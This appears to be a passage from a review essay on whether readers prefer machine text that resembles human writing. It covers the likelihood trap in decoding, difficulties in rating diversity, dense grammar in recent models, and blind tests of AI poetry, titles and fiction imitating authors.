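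A proof has to repeat the same symbols throughout and may use one lemma many times. Correctness matters most, but it doesn't determine how much a proof should repeat. Proof-checking software will accept a proof that restates a known fact twenty times, since the fact is true each time. A limit on length, or a comparison with well-written proofs, could discourage those restatements without discouraging the necessary repetition of symbols.

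## Do readers prefer text that is more like human text?

Readers mostly preferred the more human-like text when it came from GPT-2 and other early models. MAUVE ranked settings of GPT-2 almost as people did, and crowdworkers preferred a model trained against repetition to one that kept repeating itself. But much of that text had obvious faults. Once a model writes fluently, whether readers prefer more human-like text depends on who they are and which human writing it resembles.

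### The likelihood trap

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) studied how readers' ratings of a text relate to the probability a model gives it. GPT-2 Large continued the first 20 words of each of 48 web texts. Every continuation was 30 tokens long, so none could be more probable just because it was shorter. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test rated the continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

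For one test, the researchers chose 100 continuations with widely different probabilities. Average ratings rose with the log probability until it reached about −58, then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this fall the likelihood trap. One continuation of an article about the Atlanta Falcons, a football team, had a log probability of −14 because it soon copied the article's opening sentence. A reasonable continuation of the same article had a log probability of −74. At the other extreme, a continuation of a text about a phone menu consisted of garbled names and had a log probability of −229.

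A log probability of −58 over 30 tokens is a perplexity of about 7. Holtzman and colleagues measured about 12 for human text under the same model, so the best-rated machine text seems to have been more predictable than human writing. A person usually has a reason for choosing an unexpected word, while GPT-2's may be a mistake, so this result doesn't show that readers want people to write more predictably. The turning point is a rough estimate because each point on the curve averages only five continuations.

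The researchers then compared decoding methods. A cautious method can get better ratings simply by writing less varied text, so they compared the methods at equal entropy. They describe the goal as making

$$G(p)=Q(p)+\lambda H(p)$$

as large as possible, where $Q$ is the average rating of texts drawn from the distribution $p$, $H$ is its entropy, and $\lambda$ says how much variety matters for the task. A translator needs little variety and a storyteller needs a lot.

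Raters saw five continuations of the same opening together, and their ratings yielded more than 38,000 paired comparisons. Pure sampling produced the most varied text and received the worst ratings. Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling did about equally well at high entropy. At low entropy, nucleus sampling did best, followed by top-k and then temperature.

A fourth method, selective sampling, did worse than the others throughout. It draws complete texts from the model, discards any whose probability is above the turning point, and is more likely to keep the rest the more probable they are. Apart from the cutoff, this applies a temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens. Braverman and colleagues showed that this correction is sound in theory.

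Part of the reason seems to be that a text's total probability doesn't show where the unlikely words are. Thirty tokens with a probability of 15% each make a text about as probable as 29 tokens at 21% and one at 1 in 100,000, but that one token may ruin the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues paired texts of equal total probability, raters clearly preferred those written at a temperature of 0.7 to those from pure sampling. The cutoff also caused trouble because it was the same for every opening, and for some openings it removed nearly half of the samples.

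These results all come from one 2019 model and very short texts, and today's assistants rarely loop in ordinary chat. The raters also agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

### What a rating of one text misses

If $\lambda$ is zero, the formula ignores variety, and the best strategy is to write the top-rated text every time. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers "I don't know". This is a good reply, and people often use it, but a chatbot that gives it on every turn is useless. A rater who sees only one reply can't tell whether the chatbot always gives it.

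Showing raters several texts at once helps, but it also causes problems. In a pilot with graduate students in language processing, Tevet and Berant found that people rate a set of texts as less varied if the texts are bad. They don't report how large this bias is. In their main experiments, they had workers rate the quality of one text in the set first, then told them to ignore quality when judging variety. People in the pilot also struggled to judge sets of more than ten texts. Later tests showed that people can't reliably judge variety of wording separately from variety of content.

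Without such precautions, a study could make a dull model look better than it is. If raising the temperature makes the answers more varied but slightly worse, raters may report that variety has hardly improved.

### Do recent models write sentences that are hard to read?

Many people have complained that assistants have become harder to understand. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for an explanation in the grammar. They collected chats, coding sessions and school essays from nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and chats and essays from smaller open models. Software then counted constructions such as these:

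- verbs made from nouns, as in "calendar it"
- things as the subject of verbs that normally need a person or animal, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail"
- stacks of three or more nouns
- relative clauses without "that", as in "the house the contractors built"
- long distances between words that belong together grammatically
- pairs of neighboring words that never occur in a reference collection.

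All nine models used rare word pairs more often than people did, and more often made things the subjects of such verbs. Most also had longer distances between grammatically linked words, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" in conversation.

The human baselines are imperfect. For rare word pairs and unusual subjects, the only human comparison is with essays by American school students that scored 5 or 6 out of 6, and adults may write differently. For chat, the baseline is film subtitles. A model that explained mortgages exactly as a financial adviser does would still need more stacked nouns than a film character.

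Clark and colleagues therefore added a comparison that keeps the content the same. They translated each sentence into Japanese and back, then checked which constructions became rarer. Most did in chat and coding. Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording whoever wrote it, so some of this drop comes from the translation rather than the models. But translation alone can't explain why the Llama models and the pretrained version of Olmo showed little or no change in rare word pairs, and why the effect grew within the Olmo family from the pretrained to the instruction-tuned to the reasoning model.

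The study did not test any readers. Its claim about difficulty is based on earlier experiments, in which people read more slowly when words were hard to predict or when related words were far apart. The evidence that this style makes reading harder is therefore indirect, and the study doesn't show how much it slows readers or how many misunderstandings it causes. The problem also seems fixable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the difference was clear in eight of them.

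Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training for mathematics and code, where a correct answer earns a reward whether or not people can follow it and where shorter text saves tokens. To test the idea, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn event descriptions into sentences, with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each token (a different $\lambda$ from the one above). In theory, if the short version saves $\Delta$ tokens, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies its odds by

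$$e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$$

which follows from the tilting formula for reward training. With $\beta=0.04$ and a penalty of 0.03, leaving out one "that" should become about twice as likely relative to keeping it. With a penalty of 0.1, the factor is 12.

In the experiment, the short versions became more common as the length penalty rose. Without the KL penalty, the model left out "that" more than 98% of the time, even at the smallest length penalty. It also began to prefer the short form in phrases it had not trained on, such as "sure the door was locked". People leave out "that" too, but they tend to keep it when what follows is hard to predict. The experiment shows that a length penalty can cause such a change, but not that it did in the commercial models.

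### Blind tests with poems, titles and stories

In many blind tests, readers have nevertheless liked machine text as much as human text, or more. Porter and Machery (2024) ran the best-known of these tests for *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote poems in the style of Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T.S. Eliot and other famous poets. According to Smithsonian Magazine, each of 1,634 people read five poems by one poet and five imitations. They did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart, and were more likely to think a poem was human-written if it was an imitation.

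In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities. Nature Asia reports that people who weren't told who wrote the poems rated the machine's poems more favorably. People who were told that a machine wrote the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, even when a person had written them.

Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were simpler, and that untrained readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for machine incoherence. If so, readers preferred the imitations because they differed from the human poems. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, denies that the ratings show the imitations are good poetry.

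In a test with more recent models, readers gave machine and human haiku largely similar ratings. Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, gave 144 students at Japanese universities a mixture of prize-winning haiku and haiku by six models. The students correctly judged whether a haiku was by a person or a machine 49% of the time when the machine haiku came from GPT-5, 50% for Gemini 2.5, and 67% for a version of the older LLaMA-2. They gave higher ratings to the haiku they thought a person had written, but the ratings barely predicted which ones a person had actually written.

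There were only 12 human haiku, and the researchers had discarded machine haiku with the wrong number of sound units or no seasonal word. Readers' failure to spot a machine poem is also weak evidence that a model matches human writing. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes a 2018 test of Deepspeare, a much more primitive system, in which readers could tell its poems from human ones only 53% of the time. They rated its poems higher than human ones for rhyme and meter but lower for emotion and readability.

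Readers have also preferred machine text outside poetry. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared machine-written titles with the real titles of 50 medical journal articles, and preferred the machine's in 61.8% of comparisons. In a *New York Times* quiz with more than 86,000 readers, 54% preferred the machine's passages. According to the quiz's introduction, quoted in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*, the AI picked a strong piece of existing writing and wrote its own version. Much of the material in the machine's passages therefore came from the human originals.

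Results for stories vary much more. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalyzed five sets of stories with ratings from 101 readers. For four of the sets, the table gives the share of comparisons that favored the machine's text.

| Machine text | Human writers | Judges | Favored machine text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses, small fine-tuned model | Average writers | Business students | 58 |
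| Short stories, 12 models | Writing students | Literature students | 23 |
| Film synopses, GPT-4 | Novelist Patricio Pron | Literary experts | 13 |
| Short stories, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* authors | Literary experts | 2 |

Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text and estimated which ones mattered to each reader. The readers fell into two groups. Most of the non-experts cared about readability, sentence structure and a rich vocabulary. Most of the experts cared more about variety of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in emotion.

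For the study in the first row, the researchers plotted the synopses by their features. About 50 of the model's 61 texts fell in the region where human and machine texts overlapped, compared with about 39 of the 61 human texts. The readers' favorites also clustered there. The model may have won because its synopses were closer to typical human writing than the human writers' synopses were. However, these counts come from looking at a plot, and the plot leaves out much of what characterizes each text.

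The table can't establish that expertise explains the results, because the two groups of judges made different comparisons. Business students compared a model with average writers, while experts compared models with professionals. Both groups would have to judge the same texts to separate the effect of the judges' expertise from the effect of the writers' skill.

### Models trained on one author's books

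For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master's (MFA) programs in creative writing. Each writer got 20 sample passages by a prize-winning author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen, then wrote up to 450 words in that style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. The test covered 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

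The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. Each copy then learned to write its author's passages from the descriptions. The training data excluded the passages that the writers and models had to emulate.

The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers compared the human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. They saw only the two excerpts when judging quality, but also saw the author's original passage when judging style. The table gives the percentage of choices that favored the machine's excerpt.

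| Judges | Prompted, style | Prompted, quality | Fine-tuned, style | Fine-tuned, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained writers | 29 | 27 | 74 | 58 |
| College-educated readers | 51 | 57 | 80 | 70 |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the machine's excerpt with probability $p$, the ratio is

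$$\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^2$$

The ratio of 8.16 for the trained writers' judgments of fine-tuned style thus corresponds to the 74% in the table, a figure the paper also gives. The percentages for prompted models come from applying the same formula to ratios of 0.16, 0.13, 1.06 and 1.82. For the first two ratios, the trained writers chose the human excerpt two to three times as often as the machine's, although the paper describes these as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing.

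Fine-tuning brought the models' text closer to the authors' writing, and both groups then liked it better. This is the best evidence that readers can like text more when it matches human writing more closely. The researchers also compared prompting and fine-tuning author by author, so the result doesn't depend on the change from 50 authors to 30. The share of quality choices that went to the machine's text rose for 24 of the 30 authors, typically by about 13 percentage points. However, the prompted excerpts came from three models, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o.

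Whose writing a model matches matters as much as how closely it matches. Each fine-tuned model learned from one prize-winning author, so the study supports matching selected experts more than matching people in general. The choice of author also explains how a model could beat the trained writers. A perfect match to those writers would have won half of the comparisons, but the model was trained to match the author and apparently came closer than they did. The writers were imitating someone else's style, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against their own best work.

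The trained writers' dislike of prompted text was related to its recognizable patterns. Pangram, a program that detects machine text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The trained writers tended to reject excerpts that Pangram rated as more machine-like, while the college-educated readers didn't penalize them. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the removal of quirks such as clichés. But the density of clichés accounted for only 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the writers' choices, and all three style features they measured accounted for 25%, leaving most of the link unexplained.

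Even when the machine text came from a fine-tuned model, the college-educated readers favored it by a wider margin than the other group did. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion analysis, found no significant difference between the groups at that stage, but it counted one majority vote per pair, which discards much of the data. The college-educated readers hardly agreed about quality, with a kappa of 0.08 for prompted text and 0.12 for fine-tuned text. A majority can therefore favor the machine text even though many individual readers would not.

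### Which disagreements can be explained?

Expertise explains the disagreement over prompted models, since the two groups judged the same excerpts and reached opposite conclusions about their quality. It doesn't explain everything in the stories table, where some of the human writers were also much better than others. Experts also don't always prefer human writing, since the trained writers preferred the model's writing after it learned from better examples.

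Genre matters too, partly because a reader may enjoy working out a difficult line of verse but resent having to work out a bug report. *Parallelisms and deviations* compared poems with proverbs and humorous couplets, and found that the poems got the highest ratings for beauty but the lowest for comprehensibility. The constructions that Clark and colleagues counted are therefore more likely to be a fault in a coding session than in a poem.

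The apparent conflict between that study and the poetry tests may be due to the age of the models. Porter and Machery's readers probably liked ChatGPT-3.5 because it wrote more simply than famous poets, whereas the complaints about dense sentences concern models from 2026. The smaller Llama and Olmo models without reasoning training were also closest to the student essays in their word pairs and verbs. Both findings can be true if models used to be easier to read than the human text they were compared with and have since become harder.

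None of the blind tests measured how much a model's answers to the same request vary. In the fine-tuning study, each author's model supplied only one excerpt, which was compared with excerpts by three trained writers in turn. A model that wrote nearly the same 450 words on every attempt would have received the same score. Readers' preference for single machine texts is therefore compatible with the finding that assistants give very similar answers. To find out whether this similarity bothers people, researchers would have to give them ten stories from one model and ten from ten different writers, and ask which set they would rather read.
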